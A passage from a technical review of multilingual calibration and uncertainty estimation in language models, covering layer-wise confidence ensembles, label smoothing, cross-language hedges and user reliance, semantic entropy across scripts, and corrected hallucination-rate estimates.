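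In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. Using layer 29 of 32 instead of the last layer lowered Llama's average ECE by about 9 points, with reductions of more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi, but slightly worsened calibration in English. The pattern was much the same in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the main difference is between English and the other languages.

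Zhou and colleagues attribute this to English-heavy training, which they say has biased the final layer. That fits *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, which found that probes that predict question difficulty transfer less well between languages when trained on late layers than on early ones. But neither result shows that English training is responsible. The missing option probabilities suggest a simpler partial explanation. If Llama's last layer gives some probability to a word or space in the target script, its confidence in the option letter falls, and an earlier layer may not have made that shift yet. Rescaling the four options' probabilities to add up to 1 would show how much of the gain remains.

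Their fix, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), uses labelled questions to pick a set of well-calibrated layers for each language and averages the confidence from those layers. The table gives the averages on new MMMLU questions. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to accuracy, were fitted once for all languages together.

| Method | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya Brier | Aya AUROC |
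|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Last layer + temperature scaling | 0.23 | 0.226 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.238 | 0.68 |
| Last layer + isotonic regression | 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.220 | 0.68 |
| LACE | 0.06 | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| LACE + isotonic regression | 0.03 | 0.205 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.215 | 0.67 |

LACE clearly helps Llama, improving the Brier score and AUROC as well as the doubtful ECE. It does not improve Aya's ranking, and isotonic regression on the last layer beats it on both ECE and Brier score. Aya is overconfident in every language, which a single correction can largely fix. LACE also used the language of each question, an advantage the simpler methods lacked. A fair comparison would fit a separate temperature for each language on the same labelled data.

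LACE needs access to the model's internals and 1,000 labelled questions per language. With 500 questions, it picked nearly the same layers (an overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure ECE with these smaller sets, so it is unclear how much using fewer labels would affect it. Choosing layers on Belebele and using them on MMMLU lowered Llama's ECE on MMMLU from 0.22 to 0.16, less than half of the gain from choosing them on MMMLU itself. With 20% of the language labels wrong, ECE rose by only 0.003.

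The gains were smaller on short factual questions with open answers, which are closer to what people ask. On MKQA, a multilingual question set, LACE lowered Llama's average ECE outside English from 0.26 to 0.21 but raised it in English from 0.16 to 0.18. That experiment had only 100 questions per language, so chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.1.

### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

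After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example requests with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Most of the examples are in English or other high-resource languages. Huang and colleagues tested how this affects calibration in other languages. They tuned the base versions of Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three public datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu 3) and compared the results on GlobalMMLU, a four-option exam in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options and covers 29 languages.

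They also tuned each model with label smoothing. Ordinary training rewards a model for raising the probability of the reference answer to 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to (1 − β) + β/K and gives every other label a target of β/K, where K is the number of labels and β sets the strength of the smoothing. With four labels and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025, so a model that gives the reference a probability of 0.99 is penalised for exceeding the target. In instruction tuning, the labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the same β gives the reference token a target just above 0.9. Three of the same researchers had used this method in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025).

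The table gives accuracy and then ECE on GlobalMMLU for selected cases.

| Model and tuning data | Language | Base model | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | English | 46.1%, 0.032 | 52.9%, 0.311 | 52.3%, 0.045 |
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | Yoruba | 27.6%, 0.068 | 29.6%, 0.240 | 29.0%, 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | English | 60.3%, 0.020 | 60.9%, 0.092 | 59.9%, 0.049 |
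| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | Swahili | 35.6%, 0.039 | 36.2%, 0.072 | 36.5%, 0.045 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | Amharic | 25.6%, 0.072 | 24.9%, 0.144 | 25.5%, 0.204 |

Tuning Gemma on data that contained no Yoruba raised its accuracy in Yoruba by 2 points and its ECE from 0.07 to 0.24, so the model became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. The base and tuned models differ only in the tuning, so the tuning caused the change.

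These results do not show that calibration worsens more in low-resource languages. ECE rose more in English than in Yoruba for Gemma, and more in English than in Swahili for Llama. Accuracy in the low-resource languages is also near the 25% expected from guessing, where base models tend to have a low ECE because they are unsure of everything. The models tested are small, and larger ones go through longer training pipelines that may affect calibration differently.

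Label smoothing improved calibration on average. Over the 42 languages, models tuned on OpenHermes or Tulu 3 had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.32 without smoothing and between 0.03 and 0.05 with it, with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect was much weaker with Alpaca (for Gemma, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.17) and on MMLU-ProX, where one Llama model improved by only 0.006. Smoothing sometimes made calibration worse, as with Mistral in Amharic, where β = 0.2 raised ECE further to 0.32. The method needs no data in the low-resource language, but users need control over training and should check calibration in each language afterwards.

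### Are low-resource languages always overconfident?

Many researchers describe the problem outside English as overconfidence, and by 2022 studies of older models had found poor calibration in languages such as Swahili. When a model is tested in another language instead of English, its confidence usually falls less than its accuracy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, confidence fell about half as much. But five models in that study were underconfident in English, so a shift toward overconfidence could leave such a model better calibrated in Swahili than in English.

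Llama was underconfident on MMMLU in 13 of 15 languages. Some of this is probably an artefact of the missing option probabilities, which lower every score. The direction of the gap also depends on the task and the type of score. In Japanese, Llama's confidence on MMMLU was 19 points below its accuracy. On MKQA, it answered 18% of the Japanese questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.45 when Zhou and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it was almost certainly overconfident. Aya was overconfident in English as well. It is therefore unsafe to apply a correction that assumes a direction in advance, and the signed gap has to be measured on the same task and with the same score that the system will use.

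A tester who finds a gap can check the possible causes in order of cost.

| Pattern in the weaker language | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy well below guessing | Answer extraction | Read 50 replies and score only the listed options |
| Larger signed gap, similar AUROC | Scores at the wrong level | Fit a temperature on half the questions and test it on the rest |
| Lower AUROC | Scores that carry little information | Try another confidence method or an earlier layer |
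| Base model calibrated, tuned model overconfident | Instruction tuning | Run both versions on the same questions |

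## Judging hedges and expressions of certainty in different languages

Most users never see a model's confidence score, only the wording of its answer, and "I think it was 2004" suggests more doubt than "It was certainly 2004". Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how committed a speaker is to a claim. Hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" weaken the claim, and strengtheners such as "certainly" and "I am sure" make it stronger. If a model's wording is a good guide to its accuracy, its strongly worded answers should be right more often than its hedged ones. Testing this in several languages requires finding out how strong each marker sounds to speakers of that language.

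### Why a translated hedge can change strength

People often hedge when they are not in doubt. They do it to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*). How much people normally hedge depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, by Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, reviews linguistic research showing that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers use weak ones such as "I think" or "maybe" by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. A Japanese reader may therefore take "I think" as ordinary politeness.

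Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, measured how strong translated probability phrases sound to people. Fifty native speakers each of English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic read phrases describing the chance of winning a prize and coloured in the matching share of a 100-square grid. Participants rated the Mandarin translation of "probable" (可能) 22 points lower than the English word, and the German translation of "likely" (möglich) 26 points lower.

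Some of this comes from the translators' choices, since "möglich" is closer to "possible". But the translators often disagreed about the right word. All three chose the same phrase for eight of the 18 expressions in French and in German, and for only one in Mandarin. Phrases such as "almost certain", "chances about even" and "almost no chance" showed no significant differences between the five languages, so they are safer to translate than "likely" or "probable".

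Speakers of a single language also disagree about what these expressions mean. According to Ulmer and colleagues, English speakers use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found so much variation among Dutch speakers that it calls a fixed table matching phrases to numbers infeasible.

Models may also interpret the same phrase differently in two languages. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned probabilities to 17 phrases in English and Chinese. Most differences between the languages were small, but the median for "highly likely" differed by 10 percentage points in both models, and the median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. One possible reason is that a common Chinese word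 for "doubt" (怀疑) can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is probably true. Each median comes from only about 15 estimates.

A model can also learn to hedge as a matter of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a small model trained on Classical Chinese, whose texts use formulas such as "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its replies on material like its training texts and 3.5% on unfamiliar material, whereas a reader would want more hedging on unfamiliar material. The model is far smaller than commercial assistants and was not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to them.

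### Scoring the strength of an answer's wording

Rathi and colleagues collected expressions from native speakers instead of translating an English list. Ten crowdworkers per language each wrote five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. The researchers put the ten most common into the examples in their prompts so that the model would add such an expression to each answer.

Speakers of each language then rated the markers in the model's replies from 1 to 7. The researchers treated replies that differed only in the answer, such as "I think it is A" and "I think it is B", as the same expression. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. Three people rated each expression, and the majority decided its category. The researchers left out the roughly 5% with no majority.

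A translated list would have failed because equivalent phrases received different ratings in different languages. "I think it is X" counted as moderate in French ("je pense que c'est X") and German ("ich denke, dass es X ist") but as weak in Japanese ("X da to omou"). "It is likely X" was moderate in English, but its German equivalent, "es ist wahrscheinlich X", was weak.

The last step is to compute the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, which Rathi and colleagues call the overconfidence rate. This rate can be above zero even if the model is not overconfident in the usual sense. If speakers take "I am sure" to mean a 95% chance of being right, a calibrated model will be wrong in 5% of the answers it words that way.

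Raters agreed only moderately in English (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45) and less in Mandarin (0.26). The researchers had chosen raters whose judgments on 15 sample replies were closest to their own. This excludes careless raters, but it may also exclude people who interpret a phrase differently from the researchers, and a cross-language study should include those differences. A tester could instead ask native speakers, "If a system worded 100 answers this way, how many would you expect to be right?" and use the average reply as the phrase's confidence score when computing ECE.

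### How often strongly worded answers are wrong

Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran an early test on a version of GPT-3.5. They machine-translated 1,000 English trivia questions into Amharic, Dutch, German, Hindi and Spanish, and had native speakers correct the translations. One native speaker per language judged whether each answer was right and how confident it sounded. The prompts did not ask the model to express confidence or doubt.

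The model worded 98% to 100% of its answers confidently in every language except Amharic. Its accuracy was 83% in English, 70% in Spanish and about 13% in Hindi, so nearly nine in ten confident Hindi answers were wrong. In Amharic, 72% of the answers were unintelligible and fewer than 1% were correct. The model's probabilities correlated with correctness in every language except Hindi (coefficients from 0.23 to 0.40), but with confident wording only in Spanish and Dutch, and only weakly.

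Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in five languages on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an English exam set. They asked each question three times with different examples in the prompt. The table compares the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong with the overall error rate, which is calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers wrong | GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong | Llama-3.1-70B, all answers wrong | Llama-3.1-70B, strongly worded answers wrong |
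|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 42% | 43% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 66% | 66% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 54% | 53% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | 44% | not given |

In every language, GPT-4o's error rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on strongly worded answers than on its answers overall. Its strong wording was therefore about as informative in Mandarin as in English, and most of the gap between 11% and 18% probably comes from GPT-4o making more errors in Mandarin. Llama's strong wording was almost uninformative in every language.

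The gap between languages is larger when the count includes how often the model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Strongly worded wrong answers therefore made up about 5% of its marked answers in English, 8% in German and 14% in Mandarin. In Japanese the figure was at most 6%, because the model hedged 59% of its answers.

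These comparisons are weaker than one would expect from the number of questions. GPT-4o added a marker as instructed in only 29% of its English replies and 23% of its Mandarin ones, compared with 89% in French. The researchers dropped the other replies, so the English and Mandarin rates come from different subsets of the questions. If GPT-4o added markers more readily on easy subjects in one language than in another, that alone could create a gap between the rates. Comparing only questions that received a marker in both languages would avoid this problem.

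The German results for Llama are doubtful too. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 23% in German, compared with 44% on the professional translation used in *Beyond the Final Layer*. Rathi and colleagues used machine translations, and only the Japanese ones had been checked by hand, so bad translations or faulty answer extraction may have lowered the German score.

### How often people follow the answer

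Rathi and colleagues also tested whether people act on the markers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. The questions were hard geography trivia, so participants could seldom rely on their own knowledge. Participants saw only the start of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later.

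To estimate how often someone who gets a strongly worded answer will accept a false one, the researchers multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strongly worded replies that people followed.

| Language | People followed strong wording | GPT-4o: false answers accepted | Llama-3.1-8B: false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 9% | 34% |
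| German | 62% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 12% | 55% |

The GPT-4o estimate is about 1.6 times as high for Japanese as for English. People followed strong wording 1.2 times as often in Japanese, and GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 1.3 times as often, so the model's errors contribute slightly more to the difference than readers' behaviour.

In every language, people followed strongly worded replies more often than hedged ones. But the Japanese speakers followed replies with any kind of marker, including hedges, more often in Japanese than in English. The same people did both halves of the test, so general trust in AI cannot explain the difference. French and German speakers responded to weak and moderate markers in their own languages about as they did in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese do not protect readers as much as an English speaker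 would expect.

The published estimates leave out hedged answers, although these matter most in Japanese. Suppose a model hedges 60 of 100 Japanese answers and 18 of those are wrong. If readers follow half of the hedged answers, they accept 9 false ones, and if they follow a fifth, they accept 3 or 4. A full estimate would add up the false answers that readers accept from plain replies and from replies with weak, moderate and strong markers. The study shows reliance on weak markers only in charts, so this total cannot be calculated precisely.

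Whether reliance counts as overreliance also depends on the model's accuracy. GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were right 85% of the time, so following 79% of them is not obviously excessive, at least for trivia. Following the same share of Llama-3.1-8B's strongly worded Japanese answers is clearly excessive, because 70% of them were wrong. Participants also risked nothing by trusting a false answer, and people might check more often when a question concerns their health or money.

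### Gaps in the evidence

The reliance study included only high-resource languages and used models from 2024. Krause and colleagues covered Hindi and Amharic, but with a model that could barely write Amharic. There is therefore little basis for predicting how current models hedge in a language such as Swahili, or how Swahili speakers would respond.

Later studies do not show whether the 11% and 18% rates hold for newer models, so the rates should not be quoted as describing them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability that each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers, averaging about 51 for "possible", compared with 37 for people. All the expressions were in English, and the study did not check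 whether models use them accurately in their own answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) leaves other cultural settings to future work.

### What to test before relying on a hedge

A developer who wants hedges to warn users should check whether the model hedges in each language without being told to. This test should use the product's real prompt, because examples that contain hedges or expressions of certainty, like those Rathi and colleagues used, encourage the model to add them. The test should also count plain statements separately. Rathi and colleagues note that people in earlier work followed plain answers more often than strongly worded ones, so a model that never hedges can be as misleading as one that writes "certainly".

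The next check is whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain and strongly worded ones. If 10% of strongly worded answers and 25% of hedged ones are wrong, 100 answers of each kind per language are enough to distinguish the two rates, since the gap is nearly three standard errors. If the rates are about the same, as they were for Llama, the hedges give no useful information and better translations will not help.

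Native speakers should then judge the phrases the model uses, in the kinds of questions the product handles. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A phrase that works for trivia may therefore give the wrong impression in medical advice. Finally, a small version of the reliance experiment can show whether users check hedged answers more often than plain ones.

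A model that expresses doubt well in one form may do so poorly in another. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 short puzzles that lacked the information needed for a definite answer. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could use words such as "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The study tested one small model on English logic puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to factual questions in other languages. Developers should still test the form of expression that users will see.

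If a hedge fails these checks in a language, the developer can replace it with a direct statement such as "This answer may be wrong, so please check it." Readers are less likely to mistake this for politeness, but it needs the same checks with native speakers.

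## Estimating uncertainty in free-form answers outside English

The probability a model assigns to a free-form answer depends on the wording as well as on what the model knows. To address this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning rather than wording. A second model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and most of the problems outside English arise in this step.

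### How semantic entropy works

The developer samples several answers, as for an agreement score, and an entailment model compares them. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers, because "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" but does so as a reply to the question. The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

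SE = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, estimated most simply as the share of samples in that group, and the sum runs over all groups. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats. Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping answers by meaning with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

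### One name in two scripts

Suppose the answer to a Marathi question is the city of Solapur. Eight of the ten samples name Solapur, one names Pune and one names Nashik, so the entropy over the three groups is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.64 nats.

Now suppose that four of the eight answers are written "Solapur" and four सोलापूर, and that the entailment model does not match the two spellings. The groups become 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises to 1.19 even though the meaning of the answers has not changed. The score would be the same if the eight answers were split evenly between two different cities. If the developer had set a threshold of 1 nat on English data, the system would answer in the first case but decline when the spellings are mixed.

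Splitting a group with share p of the samples in half adds p × ln 2 to the entropy, so the error is largest when the model's answers are most consistent. If all ten samples name Solapur, five in each of two scripts, the entropy is 0.69 instead of 0.

The same thing happens when a model answers partly in another language. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, screened Burmese replies by their share of Burmese characters. Using cut-offs chosen by looking at the data, they counted a reply as Burmese above 80% and as mixed between 50% and 80%, and excluded anything lower from their similarity scores. The check takes little compute and works for any language with its own script, but it cannot separate Swahili from English, and it penalises a good reply that contains a drug name in Latin letters. For semantic entropy, it is better to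 keep mixed-language samples and convert them to one script, since dropping them changes the shares of the remaining groups.

### Entailment models outside English

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on an English set of sentence pairs (MNLI), to judge whether answers had the same meaning. They labelled 300 of their own cases by hand and found that the model was correct 92.7% of the time on one English question set and 95.5% on another. Those figures don't measure its accuracy in Marathi. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the same English model, and in some runs cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens. That limit could truncate answers in languages whose words split into many tokens.

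Trivedi and colleagues found that entailment can fail badly in a low-resource language. They asked three models 50 Armenian questions, used an entailment classifier to compare each answer with the reference, and had people check the answers too. When Llama 3.1 70B answered from a supporting paragraph, the classifier labelled 21 of its right answers "neutral" (neither entailment nor contradiction) and another 9 as contradictions. It marked at most 6 as right. One of the supposed contradictions was "It was held in Tallinn", where the reference was "Tallinn".

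Armenian may not be the only cause of the classifier's errors. The study describes comparing the answer with the reference but does not mention including the question, which Kuhn and colleagues add because a bare word does not entail a sentence. However, a missing question does not explain why the classifier also accepted "weightlifting" when the reference was "wrestling", or March 1945 when it was March 1947.

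Missed matches split groups of equivalent answers, which raises semantic entropy and makes the language model look unsure. False matches lower the entropy by merging groups that should be separate, so the model looks sure. For example, if five samples give 1945 and five give 1947, merging them lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0. A single accuracy figure for the entailment model doesn't show which error is more common.

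Developers can convert numerals, calendars and names to one form before grouping, so that fewer answers with the same meaning are counted as different. They can also translate all the samples into English and use an English entailment model, but the translation may remove real differences between answers. Multilingual entailment models are another option. Trivedi and colleagues used one for Burmese because it supports the language, but a model may support a language and still be inaccurate in it. Developers can test any of these options with about 100 handwritten pairs of answers per language. Half the pairs should mean the same, including some with names in two scripts, and half should differ by a year or a place. Developers should report the error rates for the two halves separately.

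*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which replaces the groups with a graph that weights the link between each pair of samples by the number of directions in which entailment holds. A pair with entailment in only one direction gets half weight instead of none. This should reduce the effect of borderline errors, but it doesn't help when the model finds no entailment in either direction between two spellings of the same answer.

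For very short answers, a developer can often skip the entailment model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) compares methods on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than random. On outputs of one or two characters, the product of the token probabilities scored 0.71 and semantic entropy scored 0.64. On outputs of 139 to 210 characters, they scored 0.38 and 0.68. All the outputs were in English, but there is no obvious reason for a one-word answer to need semantic entropy more in Hindi.

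Few direct tests exist outside English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, a related sampling method, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In one test on capital cities, sampling-based detection for an 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.71 in English, 0.72 in German and 0.68 to 0.69 in the other three languages. For two Mistral models it was below 0.60 in every language, so the choice of model mattered more than the language. The models' first-token probabilities were also much more spread out in low-resource languages. A threshold in nats chosen on English data will therefore probably withhold more answers in Urdu, even where the uncertainty score ranks answers equally well in both languages.

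### Scoring single claims in a long answer

A model's biography of Wangari Maathai may contain twenty claims, eighteen of them right. With one score for the whole text, a reader can't tell which two to check. Sampling several answers helps little, because ten biographies will mention different facts. Methods for long answers therefore mostly use the model's probabilities within a single text.

Token probabilities combine several kinds of uncertainty, as Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues explain in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). A model may be uncertain about which fact to mention next or which synonym to use, but neither makes the text less accurate. The paper's method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate uncertainty about the fact itself, the only kind that matters for accuracy.

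Suppose a model has written "Maathai received the Nobel Peace Prize in" and its candidates for the next word are 2004 (0.45), 2006 (0.05), Oslo (0.40) and December (0.10). It writes 2004. An entailment model then compares the sentence with each alternative. "2006" contradicts "2004", so it is a competing version of the same claim. "Oslo" and "December" are neutral because they would start a different claim, so they are excluded. The score for the word is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90, compared with a raw probability of 0.45. The probability of any synonym would be added to both the numerator and the denominator. Fadeeva and colleagues use the ten most likely alternatives for each word, ignore function words, and multiply the scores of the words in a claim.

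Outside English, a poor entailment model can make CCP too confident. If it labels "2006" neutral, as the Armenian classifier did with many answers, that competing answer drops out of the denominator and the score becomes 0.45 / 0.45 = 1. The same mistake makes semantic entropy too high.

The method also needs software to split a text into claims and match each claim to the words that express it. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 and could not match about 5% of claims for one English model. *MUCH* (2025), a set of 20,700 labelled claims, comes with a free tool that splits text the same way every time, but the tool supports only English, French, Spanish and German.

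### Claim tests in Chinese, Arabic and Russian

Fadeeva and colleagues asked models for biographies of 100 people in each language and had human annotators check a set of claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of CCP, of the plain product of word probabilities, and of P(True) applied to each claim.

| Model and language | Claims checked | Unsupported | CCP | Word probabilities | P(True) |
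|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, English | 100 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 1,603 | 6% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 186 | 27% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 200 | 7.5% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 146 | 27% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

CCP had the highest score in every row, but an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 is too low for a system that hides claims automatically. The drop from English is hard to interpret because each row has a different model writing about different people. The GPT-4 row has only about 15 unsupported claims, so any of its differences could be due to chance.

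Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, allows a fairer comparison. In the LM-Polygraph tests, which used the same biography task at a larger scale, CCP reached 0.73 on Jais's Arabic claims and 0.68 on its English ones. This is some evidence that CCP can also work outside English when the model was built for the language.

GPT-4 supplied the labels in those larger tests, and it agreed with human annotators on 98% of English claims but only 89% of Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. The Russian labels look even less accurate, because the automatic pipeline marked 58.6% of the Russian claims unsupported, while people found 15.6% false in a random sample of 275. If 15.6% of the claims were false, a judge that is right 89% of the time would mark at most 27% unsupported. Something else went wrong in the labelling or the sampling, so the Russian score of 0.67 deserves little weight.

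### Training a detector on translated errors

Another approach is to train a model to mark the hallucinated words in a text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this for 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, then used this detector to estimate how often models hallucinate in each language.

They started from FAVA, an English set of about 30,000 texts with errors that a language model had inserted and marked. A translation system put it into all 30 languages, and the researchers carried the marks over to the translated words. They then tuned Llama-3-8B to read a Wikipedia reference followed by an answer and to label each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. A single detector trained on all 30 languages beat separate ones for each language, for example by about 7 F1 points on human-labelled Arabic and German text. (F1 combines precision, the share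 of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags.)

For the estimate, GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from articles in each language's own Wikipedia. Eleven open models from six families, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, answered them without seeing the articles. The detector then marked the answers, using the article's introduction as its reference.

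A detector's count is wrong in both directions, so the researchers corrected it:

Estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying the share of tokens that the detector flags by its precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the hallucinations it missed. For example, if it flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, then 80 flags are correct, 160 tokens are hallucinated in total, and the hallucination rate is 16%.

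Models wrote longer answers in languages they knew better, so their answers contained more hallucinated tokens in high-resource languages. But the hallucination rate per token did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, and Hebrew had the highest. Averaged over languages, the models' rates ranged from about 7% to 12%.

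### How much the correction decides

The extremes in that ranking are largely due to the correction. The table gives the share of tokens that the detector actually flagged, calculated from the published figures. These shares are approximate because the published rates average several versions of the detector.

| Language | Precision | Recall | Correction factor | Estimated rate | Flagged tokens |
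|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 82.8% | 33.0% | 2.51 | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Sindhi | 82.0% | 69.4% | 1.18 | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The estimated error rate in Hebrew is almost three times the rate in Sindhi, but the detector flagged only about 1.4 times as many tokens. The rest of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's 33% recall in Hebrew, which was measured on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. If the detector finds natural Hebrew errors more easily than inserted ones, Hebrew may no longer have the highest rate.

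The researchers had human annotations for five languages and compared the estimates based on them with those based on GPT-4's labels. The two sets of estimates correlated well (r = 0.83), and the researchers concluded that the GPT-4 data was good enough for the other 25 languages. But the estimates for individual languages changed more than this correlation suggests. The correction factor for German was 1.04 with GPT-4's labels and 0.79 with human ones, which lowers every German estimate by about a quarter. For Arabic, the factor rose from 1.25 to 1.39. These shifts are as large as many of the differences between languages.

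Another weakness of the formula is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the text, and a test set full of inserted errors has far more of them than ordinary answers do. If 30% of the tokens in a test set are hallucinated and the detector has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.76, its averages on the GPT-4 data, it must be flagging about 4.4% of the correct tokens. On real answers with a true hallucination rate of 5%, it would flag 8.0% of all tokens, and the formula would estimate a rate of 9.3%. With a true rate of 15%, the formula would estimate 17.6%. A threefold difference between two languages would shrink to less than twofold, which could hide a link between hallucination rate and resource level.

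A correction based on the false alarm rate avoids this:

Estimated rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the first example, the formula gives (0.080 − 0.044) / (0.76 − 0.044) = 5%. This estimate is accurate only if the detector flags real errors at the same rate as the test errors. The safest check is to have speakers of each language label a sample of tokens or claims from real answers, including some that the detector flagged and some that it did not.

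### Higher rates in Icelandic and Danish

Thoresen and Smart found that hallucination is more common in languages with less training text. They gave each model a question and a Wikipedia passage, and a small detector marked the answer tokens that the passage did not support. The table shows the share of marked tokens, then the share of answers with at least one marked token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
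|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3%, 7% | 9%, 17% | 17%, 52% | 36%, 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1%, 2% | 3%, 4% | 8%, 12% | 17%, 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2%, 3% | 5%, 6% | 8%, 13% | 20%, 27% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2%, 3% | 5%, 6% | 7%, 8% | 15%, 19% |

These rates are not corrected for detector error. Thoresen and Smart report that the detector labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. The detector flagged only 1% of tokens in English, so false alarms there were rare. The Icelandic rates are too high to rule out frequent false alarms, and some of the 15% for the largest model could be detector errors.

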